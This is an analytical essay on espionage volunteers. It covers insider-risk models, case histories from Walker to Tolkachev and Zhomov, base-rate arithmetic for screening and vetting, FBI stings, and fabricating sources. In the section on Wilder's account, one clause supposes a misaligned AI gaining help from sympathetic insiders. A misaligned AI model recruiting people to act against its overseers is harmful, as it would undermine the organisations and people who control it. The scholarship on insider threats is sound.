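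The KGB also restrained Walker. It turned down his offer of more frequent deliveries, and in Casablanca in 1977 his contact berated him for recruiting Whitworth. The KGB had warned him from the start to tell his family nothing. He told his wife anyway, and after they divorced she reported him to the FBI. He blamed the Soviets for cutting off the money, which he said left him unable to keep paying her off.

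Ames needed less help from the KGB than Walker did to do his worst damage. Solomatin explained that the names of traitors are useful once, whereas Walker gave Moscow a continuing view of how the American military thought. Cipher settings also expire, so a spy who sells them has to keep delivering. Ames handed over his list of agents less than a month after his first payment. Months later, the KGB promised him another $2 million, which in his words "sealed his cooperation". By 1989 it was giving him written questions, new dead drops and a schedule of annual meetings abroad.

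A service can also endanger a volunteer or waste what he brings. The KGB arrested so many of the agents Ames had named that the CIA began looking for a traitor. In an interview that Wilder quotes, Ames later said that if he had known, he might have "passed them out one by one". In the Second World War, Elyesa Bazna, the British ambassador's valet in Turkey, offered himself to the Germans and sold them photographs of thousands of secret documents. According to Camp, rival German officials fought over the material, and Nazi leaders discounted it because it suggested that the Allies might win.

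Hanssen came closest to working without a handler. He refused to meet the KGB or tell it who he was, and he knew how the FBI hunted spies. But he still needed someone to accept his material. In July 1993 he approached a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building, said he had worked for the KGB and offered him a package of secrets. The officer refused it, and Russia complained to the US government, apparently believing that the FBI had sent Hanssen. After he resumed spying in 1999, Russian officers repeatedly failed to collect the packages he left in dead drops, so he posted them a disk and a letter.

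## What leads an insider to volunteer

John Walker and Aldrich Ames needed money when they volunteered. But many people with security clearances have money trouble, and almost none of them offer secrets to a foreign service. Three influential accounts offer possible explanations of what else has to happen. They cover recruits as well as volunteers, but volunteers are harder to explain because they start without a recruiter, who can supply a motive, a method and a customer.

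### The critical path

The critical path is a model of how a trusted employee comes to harm their organisation. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, based it on past cases of espionage, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence. Its four elements are personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviours and problematic responses by the organisation. They tend to occur in roughly that order, and the risk grows as they accumulate. Very few employees experience all four, and even they can leave the path if the organisation steps in successfully or other circumstances improve.

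Predispositions are the traits and history a person brings to the job. Shaw and Sellers list medical or psychiatric problems that affect judgement, difficulty getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with criminal or hostile interests. They cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, of whom 20 had difficulties with alcohol and 16 had a family history of alcoholism. In a study of insiders who attacked the computer systems of critical infrastructure, 30% had significant earlier violations, such as arrests for violence or fraud. After Walker burgled a petrol station, a judge gave him a choice between the military and jail, and he enlisted.

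Stressors are events that take effort to adjust to. In another study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they communicated with a foreign government. By the time they handed over secrets, 92% had. Some increase is expected, because a longer period gives more time for something to go wrong. Shaw and Sellers give no figure for colleagues who stayed loyal, many of whom must have had a poor review too. Stress can also come from home. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian who volunteered secrets to South Africa, said he did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer.

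Concerning behaviours are signs that colleagues or managers could notice, including lateness, arguments, security violations and unreported foreign travel. Shaw and Sellers report that in a study of insider attacks involving computer systems, 80% of the offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for such behaviour.

The last element is how the organisation responds. Managers may never hear about a problem, because privacy rules keep the records from them or because colleagues don't want to ruin someone's career. Managers may also make the problem worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he began hacking the company, and after his capture he said his motive was the abrupt and humiliating way its security staff had treated him.

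Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Chelsea Manning, the Army intelligence analyst who gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. The predispositions they list include long-standing psychological difficulties, an incident in which she pulled a knife on her stepmother, and years of contact with hackers. The stressors included divorce and alcoholism in her family, bullying, lost jobs and trouble in the Army. The warning signs included a YouTube video she posted of the inside of a secure facility, for which the Army reprimanded her, and violent reactions to criticism of her performance. The Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. It let her keep her access to classified systems even when it demoted her and took away her weapon.

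The case fits the model well, but Shaw and Sellers chose it knowing how it ended. The demotion on their list also could not have contributed to Manning's decision, because it came months after November 2009, when Herbig says her offence began.

Herbig doubts that such broad models add much to the study of espionage. She argues that categories covering everyone from a gunman to an employee who carelessly emails a secret document have to be so general that many of the findings are obvious. Shaw and Sellers's other two worked examples are Benedict Arnold, who betrayed the American side in the Revolutionary War, and Aaron Alexis, who shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013.

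### Personality, crisis and opportunity

Wilder writes only about spies, mainly those who act out of self-interest. In her account, a person becomes a spy when they have personality flaws, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity at the same time. She describes three common personality types. Psychopaths manipulate people and feel no remorse. Narcissists think they are superior and take revenge on anyone who disagrees. Immature people live largely in fantasy and act on impulse.

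Her example of immaturity is William Kampiles, who joined the CIA in 1977 at 22. He wanted to be a case officer, but the agency rejected him for training and gave him a job in its operations centre, which he despised. When he kept asking for a transfer, it formally told him to stay there for two years. He smuggled out a top secret manual for a spy satellite, partly to get his supervisor into trouble. In 1978, after the agency pushed him into resigning, he sold the manual to the Soviets in Athens for $3,000. He imagined the CIA would be impressed and use him as a double agent against Moscow, so he told a former colleague that he had met a Soviet official. The FBI investigated, and he received a 40-year sentence.

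A person in crisis can become so focused on escaping the immediate problem that they stop thinking about the consequences. The crisis may not be visible to other people. Jim Nicholson was a CIA officer with a good career and a middle-class income, but he felt humiliated by his lack of savings and by what he could not afford for his children. He volunteered to spy for the Russians in June 1994, four months after Ames's arrest. He had seen how well spying paid Ames, and he thought he was too skilled to get caught.

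Wilder defines opportunity as both access to secrets and an interested customer. She leaves out people who spy as an act of self-sacrifice, so her account is a poor guide to anyone who might help a foreign service, or a misaligned AI, out of sympathy or conviction.

### An intolerable sense of failure

In *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (2010), the psychiatrist David Charney concluded that the decision to spy comes from "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". He had worked for the defence of three men who volunteered to spy, Robert Hanssen, Earl Pitts and Brian Regan, and could visit each of them for up to two hours a week over a year. He also studied published accounts of most other American cases since 1900. According to Psychology Today, he thinks a man who feels this way may "self-recruit" into a foreign service where someone else would turn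 to drink.

*The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) lists ten stages in a spy's life. A sensitising period comes first, followed by a spiral of stress and then a crisis, which the person resolves by deciding to spy. The decision makes him feel better about himself for a while, but later he feels regretful, lonely and trapped. Charney believes that he might then give himself up if offered the right incentives.

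Ames gave this theory some support in an interview that Herbig quotes. He said he had wanted the money because of what it meant about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." But the theory is hard to test, since almost anyone can name some private failure. The men Charney met had also just lost their careers and their freedom, which could make failure seem central to everything that came before. Charney argues that they were unusually open with him because he was on their side, but they also had good reason to give their own defence team a sympathetic explanation.

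### Where the accounts agree and differ

According to all three accounts, spies are trying to solve a personal problem, though most people with the same troubles never spy. The accounts also assume that most spies were loyal when they were hired. Researchers for the US government's Project Slammer interviewed imprisoned spies and found that they usually did not consider espionage until they already held a position of trust. Philby and Montes were exceptions.

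Researchers disagree mainly about what kind of person does this. Shaw and Sellers write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", and Wilder calls personality problems essential. Charney's project NOIR4USA instead describes most insider spies as essentially normal, trustworthy people who made very poor choices in very specific circumstances. If Wilder is right, an employer can look for warning signs when hiring, whereas on Charney's account there may be none until years later. The evidence does not settle the matter, because almost all of it comes from spies who were caught. Researchers usually assessed them after their capture, and seldom assessed colleagues who stayed loyal.

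The accounts also differ in emphasis. Only Shaw and Sellers treat the employer's response as a separate stage, and only Wilder lists a willing customer among the basic conditions.

### Crises among 209 American spies

Herbig's study gives some figures on how often a crisis comes first. She describes a problem that grows over several months until some event, perhaps a small one, pushes the person into acting. Someone going through a divorce, for example, might cope until one more lawyer's bill arrives. The table gives the number of people for whom published sources mention each kind of crisis.

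| Timing | Crisis or problem | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate trigger | Financial crisis | 16 | 8% |
| | Conflict at work or with another person | 16 | 8% |
| | Separation or divorce | 5 | 2% |
| | Threat to self or family | 2 | 1% |
| Within six months before spying began | Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| | Wanted money or seemed greedy | 36 | 17% |
| | Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
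| | Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| | Began an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| | Separation or divorce, including the five above | 19 | 9% |
| | Moved to a new place | 13 | 6% |
| | New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| | New partner | 10 | 5% |
| | Physical separation from partner | 8 | 4% |
| | Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| | Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

One person can appear in several rows. The triggers add up to 39, so Herbig could identify a trigger for fewer than a fifth of the 209 spies. Her figures are best read as minimums because she did not interview them, so if nobody wrote about a man's marriage, his marital problems are missing from the table.

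Debt stands out, but the 33% is hard to interpret because debt is common and Herbig has no matching figure for cleared employees who did not spy. Her table also combines volunteers and recruits, so it can't show whether crises matter more for volunteers, as one would expect if recruiters provide some of the motivation to spy.

### Why the model cannot pick out spies

Spies are so rare that even an excellent test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 1 in 10,000 employees will spy, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In a workforce of 100,000, the test would catch nine of the 10 future spies and wrongly flag about 5,000 other employees. A flagged employee would therefore have less than a 0.2% chance of being a spy.

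If *p* is the share of employees who will spy, *s* the share of spies the test catches and *f* the share of loyal employees it wrongly flags, then

false alarms per spy found = *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p*).

Making the test catch every spy would barely help, since it would still raise 500 false alarms for each one. To raise only one false alarm per spy, it could wrongly flag no more than about one loyal employee in 11,000.

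The real odds may be worse. Wilder notes that 1,220,678 top secret clearances were active in 2015, and that the FBI arrested 20 spies in 1984 and 1985, two unusually busy years. If 20 spies were hidden among the people with clearances in 2015, the same test would produce about 3,400 false alarms for each spy it found.

Some of the traits the test would have to look for are useful at work. Wilder points out that a degree of narcissism can help a case officer, whose job depends on charm and persuasion. An agency that rejected everyone with such traits would keep out a few future spies, but it would also lose good officers.

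The test gives fewer false alarms for each spy found if there is already a reason for concern about the people tested. In a group where 1 person in 100 will spy, it gives five or six. Shaw and Sellers recommend using their model in roughly this way, to assess employees who have already come to a security office's attention. They admit that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

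### Attempts to validate it

*An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a PERSEREC report, examined whether the Defense Department should give psychological tests to most or all applicants. Baweja and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed nine specialists. They found solid evidence that predispositions are related to insider attacks, but no accepted profile of an attacker, and they judged large-scale screening premature. Traits such as narcissism and introversion are too common to be much use for predicting attacks. Research cited in the report also suggests that 24% to 50% of applicants deliberately distort their answers. One alternative relies on a clinician's judgement, but it takes at least three hours per person. The specialists favoured testing more applicants, but not all of them. In the preface, PERSEREC's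 director calls the critical path a descriptive framework, not a predictive model.

The model's developers have begun to test it. In a pilot study, employees with no known problems scored 14.8 on average, employees who had been referred for investigation scored 27.0, and known offenders scored 51.7. This order is encouraging, but the offenders were old cases, and investigators search a spy's past for drinking and debt much more thoroughly than anyone else's, which may have raised the offenders' scores. A stronger test would score employees first and then wait to see who offends.

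The developers acknowledged in 2022 that such studies were still needed and that the model might miss people who give few signs, such as Ana Montes. Yet Shaw and Sellers had earlier cited her walking out of an urgent Pentagon meeting as an example of concerning behaviour. A model that can count the same person as both a visible and an invisible risk is easy to fit to past cases. The developers also hoped to add a variable that separates volunteers from recruits.

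Shaw (2024), in *From Research to Practice and Back Again*, describes a newer version of the model with more stressors, including mergers, changes of leadership, and community-wide events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. These additions came from people who work on insider risk, more than 2,000 of whom have been trained in the model. They may make the model more complete, but a stressor that nearly everyone shares does little to distinguish the few who will spy. Shaw also reports that a new 20-minute scoring tool gives results close to those of an older two-hour one, but both tools could still be wrong about who is dangerous.

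### Interrupting the path

A model that can't predict who will spy may still help an employer decide when to step in. Insiders often volunteer only after months or years of visible trouble, and other people sometimes know what they are planning. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks on financial companies' computer systems in which someone else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. Spies may be harder to notice. Herbig's sources describe only 16 of the 209 spies as behaving radically differently before they began, and Nicholson's colleagues would have seen a successful officer.

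People who do notice something often keep it to themselves. In a 1994 poll that Herbig describes, half of Americans said they would immediately report a coworker who broke security rules, and half said they would first advise the person to stop. Actual reports were extremely rare. In later focus groups, people were willing to report behaviour with a clear link to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but less willing to report drinking or marital problems. Those problems tend to come earlier, when help might do the most good.

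The false alarms matter much less if the employer responds by offering help. Investigating 555 loyal employees to find one spy would do a lot of damage and might give some of them a grievance. Debt advice or treatment for alcoholism would be worthwhile for employees who need it, even if none of them was ever going to spy. Wilder also recommends financial counselling and help with finding work for dismissed employees, since some spies began in anger after losing their jobs. But Shaw warns security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk, and Baweja and colleagues warn that psychological screening can discourage people from seeking treatment.

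A troubled employee also needs someone to accept the offer, and whoever accepts it can change what the employee does. Jeffrey Carney was an Air Force linguist in West Berlin who felt betrayed by his family and his supervisors. One night in April 1983, after everyone he asked had refused to go out with him, he drank alone and thought about suicide. In a bar he read about a Taiwanese pilot who had defected to China and been welcomed as a hero. He took a taxi to Checkpoint Charlie and walked into East Germany, intending to stay. The East German officers quickly persuaded him to return to his post and spy for them, telling him this would earn him the right to come back.

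Carney had volunteered to defect, and the people who received him suggested that he spy. He might never have crossed if the border had been farther than a taxi ride away, or if he had waited until he was sober. An impulsive volunteer may not act unless he can reach a recipient before the mood passes, and anyone with a phone can reach a foreign service that publishes instructions for contacting it online.

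## Telling a genuine volunteer from a planted one

An intelligence service that is offered secrets has to decide whether to believe a stranger it did not choose and whom its opponent may have sent.

An intelligence agency that refused every volunteer would lose some of its most valuable sources. In 1976 the CIA recalled John Hart from retirement to review its treatment of Soviet sources. In his study, later declassified in part (CIA, 2019), Hart found that nearly all the agents who supplied strategic intelligence from inside the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. The agency developed no such source in China over the same period.

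Intelligence services plant false volunteers, called dangles, for several reasons. Royden (2003), in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, writes that the KGB used dangles in Moscow to identify and expel CIA officers and to learn their methods. A dangle can also spread false information or waste an opponent's time. In wartime, he might bring the enemy a document just so that his own side could look for its contents in the enemy's coded telegrams and use them to break the code.

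### What vetting has to establish

A planted volunteer, or dangle, can pass checks of identity and access, because the opponent may send a real official with a real job. Motive is harder to check, and whether the opponent controls the volunteer is hardest of all, because a well-prepared dangle brings the same evidence a genuine volunteer would.

*Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) lists six traditional ways to check a source. A service can compare the source's reports with other sources' reports, set specific tasks, gather information about the source, use a polygraph, watch the source, or ask an agent inside the opponent's service. Few of these were practical in Moscow, where a face-to-face meeting could last no more than about seven minutes. An officer there had to rely mainly on what the source produced and how the case had begun.

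Officers therefore consider how much the material would harm the opponent. The KGB was reluctant to let its dangles carry real secrets. Ames said that nobody in the Soviet military would approve the release of even a worthless document, for fear of facing a tribunal months later. If a volunteer brings something very damaging, the opponent probably did not send them. But harmless material doesn't prove that the volunteer is a plant. They may have modest access, or may be holding back their best material until they know whom they are dealing with.

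Behaviour is a weaker guide. The KGB's foreign intelligence officers thought that immediate willingness to spy and a ready-made plan for future contact were signs of a dangle. The Interpreter's *Notes on Exposure of the Enemy's Set-Ups* describes how a contact called Veronets offered a Soviet officer "interesting info" at their first meeting. An investigation showed that the information came from Italian counterintelligence, and the notes treat his early offer as the clue the officer missed. Yet some of the best genuine volunteers have behaved the same way, and a warning sign is useful only if dangles show it more often than genuine volunteers do.

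### Fritz Kolbe

In August 1943 Fritz Kolbe, an anti-Nazi official in the German Foreign Ministry, got himself sent to Switzerland as a courier and took copies of dozens of secret documents with him. His friend Ernst Kocherthaler offered Kolbe's services to the British legation. Camp writes that Colonel Cartwright, the military attaché, politely refused and warned the Americans that Kocherthaler would probably try them next.

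Cartwright had reason to be careful, because the Swiss might have sent Kocherthaler to catch the Allies spying on neutral territory, or the Germans might have sent him to pass on false information. Allen Dulles, who represented the Office of Strategic Services (OSS) in Switzerland, knew these risks but met Kolbe anyway. He then asked the OSS's counterintelligence branch and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, to investigate Kolbe. He also told Washington to observe every safeguard, even if this prevented it from acting on some of what Kolbe revealed. Kolbe supplied more than 2,600 documents by the end of the war and asked for no payment.

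Dulles did not need to be sure Kolbe was genuine before meeting him. He could read the documents and make enquiries while treating Kolbe as a possible plant. The British attaché gave up the chance to learn more when he turned Kolbe away.

### Angleton and Nosenko

James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974, came to believe that the KGB had an agent high in the CIA and that most Soviet volunteers were plants. He had some reason for concern, since Soviet agents had reached senior positions in the British and West German services. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, also predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him and protect its agent in the CIA.

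In June 1962 another KGB officer, Yuriy Nosenko, volunteered to the CIA in Geneva. He described about ten of the same KGB operations as Golitsyn, which made some CIA officers think the KGB had sent him to confuse the investigation of Golitsyn's leads. In January 1964 he returned to Geneva and said he wanted to defect at once. He also said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had played no part in the killing.

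Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who later reviewed the files, analysed Nosenko's case in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), which Clark reposted online in *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al*. The CIA brought Nosenko to the United States and confined him in April 1964. His strict confinement lasted about three years, according to the CIA's *Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (1974). His interrogators wanted him to confess, and in 1967 they produced an 835-page report on the gaps and contradictions in his story. He had lied about embarrassing parts of his past and exaggerated his importance. When he admitted this, they treated the admissions as further proof that the KGB had sent him.

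Hart argues that the theory of a grand Soviet deception destroyed the CIA's most basic test, whether independent sources agreed. If every source might belong to the same plot, none could be counted as independent. Nosenko suggested that the agency try to recruit two of his friends, the Soviet diplomats Vladimir Suslov and Vasiliy Vakhrushev. The CIA had separate evidence that both might be open to an approach, but the officers who suspected Nosenko took this as a sign that the KGB was offering the two men as bait, even though contradictory evidence would also have made them distrust him.

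The CIA changed its mind after reassigning the case. Bruce Solie, a security officer, spent nine months questioning Nosenko in a friendly way and concluded in 1968 that he was genuine. Three officers then examined the 14 oddities that at least one of them thought important, and two of the three accepted him. He regained full freedom in 1969.

The evidence now strongly suggests that Nosenko was genuine. Heuer found that in three of the most important cases that Nosenko and Golitsyn both reported, Nosenko's fuller information allowed Western services to end the KGB's operations. A top secret KGB list from 1969 also records that a Soviet court had sentenced Nosenko to death in his absence. The KGB issued the list to its own regional offices, so it is unlikely to have been meant to deceive the CIA. Tennent Bagley, who had led the case against Nosenko, was still arguing that he was a plant in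 1981, but another CIA investigation rejected his arguments.

### Gerber's review and what followed

In July 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA case officer, completed a study of sources and volunteers whom Angleton had condemned as plants. The Washington Times (2019) says Gerber reviewed 15 years of cases in which the agency had turned Soviets away. He concluded that most of them had probably been genuine. The study became influential after Angleton's forced retirement in 1974 and made the Soviet division more willing to deal with volunteers.

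But the reaction went too far. Paul Redmond, a former head of CIA counterintelligence whom Orleans quotes, said that officers became unwilling to believe their own sources might be frauds or under hostile control, particularly when promotions were at stake. An editor introducing Heuer's article similarly writes that clearing Nosenko helped make officers reluctant for years to suspect even Aldrich Ames.

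Gerber had also found that the KGB had not used its own staff officers as dangles in any of the cases he studied, apparently because a real officer might defect and reveal too much. The Soviet division gradually turned this finding into a rule of thumb that a KGB staff officer who volunteered was unlikely to be a plant.

### Adolf Tolkachev

CIA headquarters was still slow to accept volunteers despite the new attitude. In January 1977 a Russian walked up to the CIA chief in Moscow at a petrol station, asked if he was American and left a note on his car seat proposing a meeting, with sketches of two possible sites. The man was Adolf Tolkachev, the radar engineer who became one of the agency's most valuable Soviet agents, but he had not given his name or shown that he knew anything secret.

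Headquarters refused to answer because it feared a dangle that would disrupt other operations in Moscow, and it did not want a scandal just before the new secretary of state's visit. Tolkachev approached the CIA chief three more times by May without success. In December he gave a letter to a man with an American-plated car, who delivered it to the embassy. This time he included two pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft.

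The agency's experts found the pages very interesting, but did not think that losing the information would do the Soviet Union "grave damage". Royden writes that a volunteer apparently had to meet this standard before headquarters would risk a meeting. Headquarters refused again in January 1978. A cautious volunteer could hardly have met the standard, because he would have had to give his most dangerous secrets to strangers who had ignored him for a year.

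In February 1978 Tolkachev wrote that he was afraid to identify himself on paper, while the Americans were afraid to contact him without knowing who he was. He gave them all but two digits of his telephone number, then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, each showing one of the missing digits. The wife of Gardner Hathaway, the new CIA station chief, drove past and wrote down the digits.

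By then the Pentagon had happened to tell the CIA that it badly wanted information on Soviet aircraft electronics, and headquarters agreed to respond. Two calls to Tolkachev's home failed because his wife answered. On 1 March he handed over 11 more pages with his name and address and said he would give up if nobody replied. A case officer reached him by telephone four days later, almost 14 months after his first approach.

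The CIA continued to test him by having him send three letters in secret writing. Their contents finally convinced senior managers that he was genuine. An officer first met him on New Year's Day 1979. American military experts found that his information agreed fully with what they had learned from photographs and intercepted communications. It also described new weapons in detail that they could not have obtained by technical means for years, if ever.

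### Vasili Mitrokhin

In March 1992 Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist, walked into a British embassy in the Baltic states. He said he had written several volumes about KGB operations abroad. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000) says he had already offered his documents to the Americans without success. The British invited him back, and in April he gave MI6 officers more than 2,000 typed pages. One volume listed hundreds of KGB agents and contacts in the United States.

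Mitrokhin had left the KGB in 1984, so he no longer had access to its files. But to plant such an archive, the KGB's successor would have had to expose a huge number of people, which made deception very unlikely. The CIA later called the material "the biggest CI [counterintelligence] bonanza of the postwar period". The British government told Parliament that the archive's authenticity had been "proved beyond doubt" (Hansard, 2000).

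Kolbe, Tolkachev and Mitrokhin are famous because they kept trying after someone refused them. A volunteer who gave up after one refusal would probably have left no record outside a closed file. According to Hart, nobody knows how many more Soviet agents and defectors the CIA might have gained by handling volunteers better.

### The KGB officer on the night train

In May 1987 a KGB officer slipped documents to Jack Downing, the CIA chief in Moscow, on the overnight train to Leningrad. The officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around the city. He wrote that his marriage was failing and that he wanted to leave for America. The KGB had actually sent him to help protect Ames by persuading the CIA that it had lost its agents through skilful Soviet surveillance and its own mistakes.

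Zhomov was a staff officer, so by the Soviet division's rule of thumb he was unlikely to be a plant. Orleans thinks Ames had probably told the KGB about the rule. Ames also coached the KGB on improving its dangles.

The KGB also staged evidence to support Zhomov's story. He warned the CIA that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers, and over the following months people who matched his descriptions appeared. He also supplied an accurate list of the CIA's lost agents, which the KGB could safely share because it had already arrested them. The CIA knowingly dealt with the false volunteers to avoid exposing Zhomov, and they soon took up most of its Moscow station's time.

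Gerber, who by then ran the Soviet division, was suspicious of Zhomov from the start. He and his deputy, Redmond, accepted Zhomov because he would be valuable if genuine, and if he was a plant, his reports might show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. But Zhomov controlled when and how they communicated. When the CIA asked a hard question, he said he would reveal his best secrets after he reached America, but he never asked when he could leave. Some managers worried that tougher questions would offend him.

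In late 1989 a KGB defector who had known Zhomov said that he was happily married. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were voting after each exchange of messages on whether he was genuine, and the majority voted yes only about half the time. They finally tested him by offering to get him out. The CIA gave him an altered American passport and a route through Estonia to Finland for that July, but he never arrived.

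This test exposed Zhomov as a dangle because it required him to do something the KGB would not allow. It came after three years, during which he had learned about the CIA's methods and probably taken its money. His reports had also led the agency to dismiss information from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer, as possibly KGB-controlled.

### Cuba, East Germany and Khost

The CIA also accepted many agents who were secretly working for Cuba and East Germany. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who defected in 1987, revealed that Havana controlled nearly all of the agency's supposed agents in Cuba. Markus Wolf, the former head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later boasted that his side had controlled every CIA agent there. Some of these agents were false volunteers, but others had reported to their own governments that CIA officers had approached them,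 so a service that chooses its own sources may still end up with ones its opponent controls.

The CIA began developing a formal system for checking its agents in 1987 and introduced it in 1991. But on 30 December 2009 Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan, killing seven CIA officers and contractors, a Jordanian intelligence officer and an Afghan. Guards had not searched him before he reached the officers waiting to meet him.

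Balawi was a recruit rather than a volunteer. Jordanian intelligence had arrested him early that year for his writing on jihadist websites, pressured him and believed it had won him over. He went to Pakistan and sent back evidence that he was close to al-Qaeda's leaders, including details about the health of its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri. The militants in Pakistan could regard him as a volunteer, since he offered to help them against the people who had sent him. A Jordanian officer had warned a CIA officer that Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda, but the warning did not reach the base. The officers there had hoped he would lead them to Zawahiri and wanted to show him respect.

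### Why a good test can still mislead

When genuine volunteers are rare, even an accurate test can pass more false volunteers than genuine ones. Screening employees for future spies has the same problem. Suppose that 100 people approach a service and only five are genuine. The other 95 may include fabricators and fantasists as well as plants. If a test is right 90% of the time for both groups, it passes an average of 4.5 genuine volunteers and 9.5 others, so only about 32% of those who pass are genuine.

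A second test that is just as accurate helps a great deal, provided that its errors are independent of the first test's.

| Stage | Genuine | Not genuine | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approaches | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Pass one test | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| Pass two tests | 4.05 | 0.95 | 81% |

After the second test, however, the service has turned away almost one in five of the genuine volunteers. Someone as persistent as Tolkachev might come back, but others will not.

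The tests are not independent if the opponent has prepared its dangle to pass both. If dangles pass a test as often as genuine volunteers do, the test provides no information, however accurate it was in the past. Ames brought the KGB closer to producing such dangles when he told it how the CIA judged volunteers. The KGB had arranged both Zhomov's position in the service and his accurate warnings about dangles, which looked like separate points in his favour.

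The answer also depends heavily on how many volunteers are genuine to begin with. If half are, 90% of those who pass one test will be genuine. Gerber's review suggests that Angleton's most damaging mistake was to assume that genuine Soviet volunteers were extremely rare. Someone who believes that only one in 1,000 is genuine should still conclude that a volunteer who passes the test is almost certainly a plant.

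A service can take the next step before it is certain. After one test, about two false volunteers remain for every genuine one, so another meeting is worthwhile if a genuine source would help the service more than about twice as much as a false one would harm it. Those odds were good enough for Dulles to read Kolbe's documents. Headquarters feared losing another officer in Moscow, so it wanted better odds before meeting Tolkachev.

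### The volunteer's risk

Volunteers also have trouble checking whom they have reached, and the FBI exploits this in stings. In Herbig's study, John Charlton, a retired Lockheed engineer, and Brian Orr, who had worked at an Air Force research laboratory, both dealt with undercover FBI agents.

Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer who worked on submarine reactors, took more precautions than most. In April 2020 he mailed a package of documents to a foreign government, with instructions for contacting him through encrypted email. Although the government was real, it did not want what he was selling and gave the package to the FBI, whose agents replied posing as its representatives and caught him.

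He was suspicious of the reply and asked for a signal from a building in Washington associated with the country. The FBI arranged one over a holiday weekend in May 2021 and paid him $100,000 in cryptocurrency during the operation. A real foreign service might have shown good faith in the same ways, so he could not tell from the signal or the money whom he was dealing with. He left a memory card hidden in a peanut butter sandwich at a dead drop in West Virginia while his wife, Diana, kept watch. The FBI arrested them in October 2021, and a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison and her to more than 21.

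Nathan Laatsch was a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency division that deals with insider threats. According to prosecutors, he wrote to a friendly foreign government in March 2025, offering it classified material because he disagreed with the Trump administration. The FBI learned of the offer, and an agent posing as an official of that government replied. Prosecutors say Laatsch copied secrets onto notepaper at work and left a memory stick for his supposed contact in a Virginia park. He later said he wanted the country's citizenship. The FBI arrested him that May.

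In August 2025 the FBI also arrested Taylor Lee, a 22-year-old soldier at Fort Bliss in Texas. Prosecutors accused him of giving a memory card with information about the Army's main battle tank to a man he believed represented Russia. Stings can deter people they never catch, because anyone who reads about these cases has reason to suspect that a foreign officer who welcomes an offer to spy is really an undercover agent. The KGB's dangles made the CIA similarly wary, and it refused Tolkachev for over a year because it feared he was one of them.

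## Volunteers who fabricate, imagine or exaggerate

A volunteer can be worthless even if no hostile service sent them. Some invent their secrets, some sincerely believe in secrets that don't exist, and some have much less to offer than they claim. Checks designed to catch planted volunteers tend to miss these people because they have no controller to detect.

### Four kinds of worthless volunteer

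A fabricator invents information, or the access it supposedly came from, usually for money or some other reward. Fabricators easily pass the test of whether their material would harm the opponent, because they can make an invented secret look as damaging as they like without giving away anything real.

A deluded volunteer believes his own story, just as some people believe that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission. An interviewer or polygraph examiner looking for signs of deceit may therefore find none. Some delusions are obvious, but real secret programmes can also sound far-fetched, so an officer who dismisses every strange story will miss some true ones.

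Self-promoters are insiders who exaggerate their access. Their names and jobs check out, and their first documents may be genuine. The officer then has to work out how much of their claimed access is real, which requires knowing a good deal about the organisation he is trying to learn about.

Finally, some volunteers tell a service what it wants to hear. An officer's questions reveal what interests him, and a source who wants to please him can adjust the answers to match. The resulting reports may agree with what the service already believes because the service supplied much of their content. Such a source may have started out honest. One person can also fit more than one of these descriptions.

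### Paper mills

After the Second World War the United States wanted intelligence from the Soviet bloc but had few sources there. Groups of political exiles offered to supply it, but some were "paper mills", which produced reports in bulk from newspapers, rumour and imagination and sold them to any service that would pay. One was the Association of Hungarian Veterans, led by a former general, András Zákó. It had some real agents in Hungary but lost most of the good ones, and communist security services penetrated it.

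It was easy for exiles to sell invented intelligence to the Americans. A draft CIA history quotes a description of the agency in the early 1950s, when it had "too much money and too many people" and its officers were signing up agents by the hundreds. If two agencies bought the same invented report from the same exiles, each could also mistake the other's copy for confirmation.

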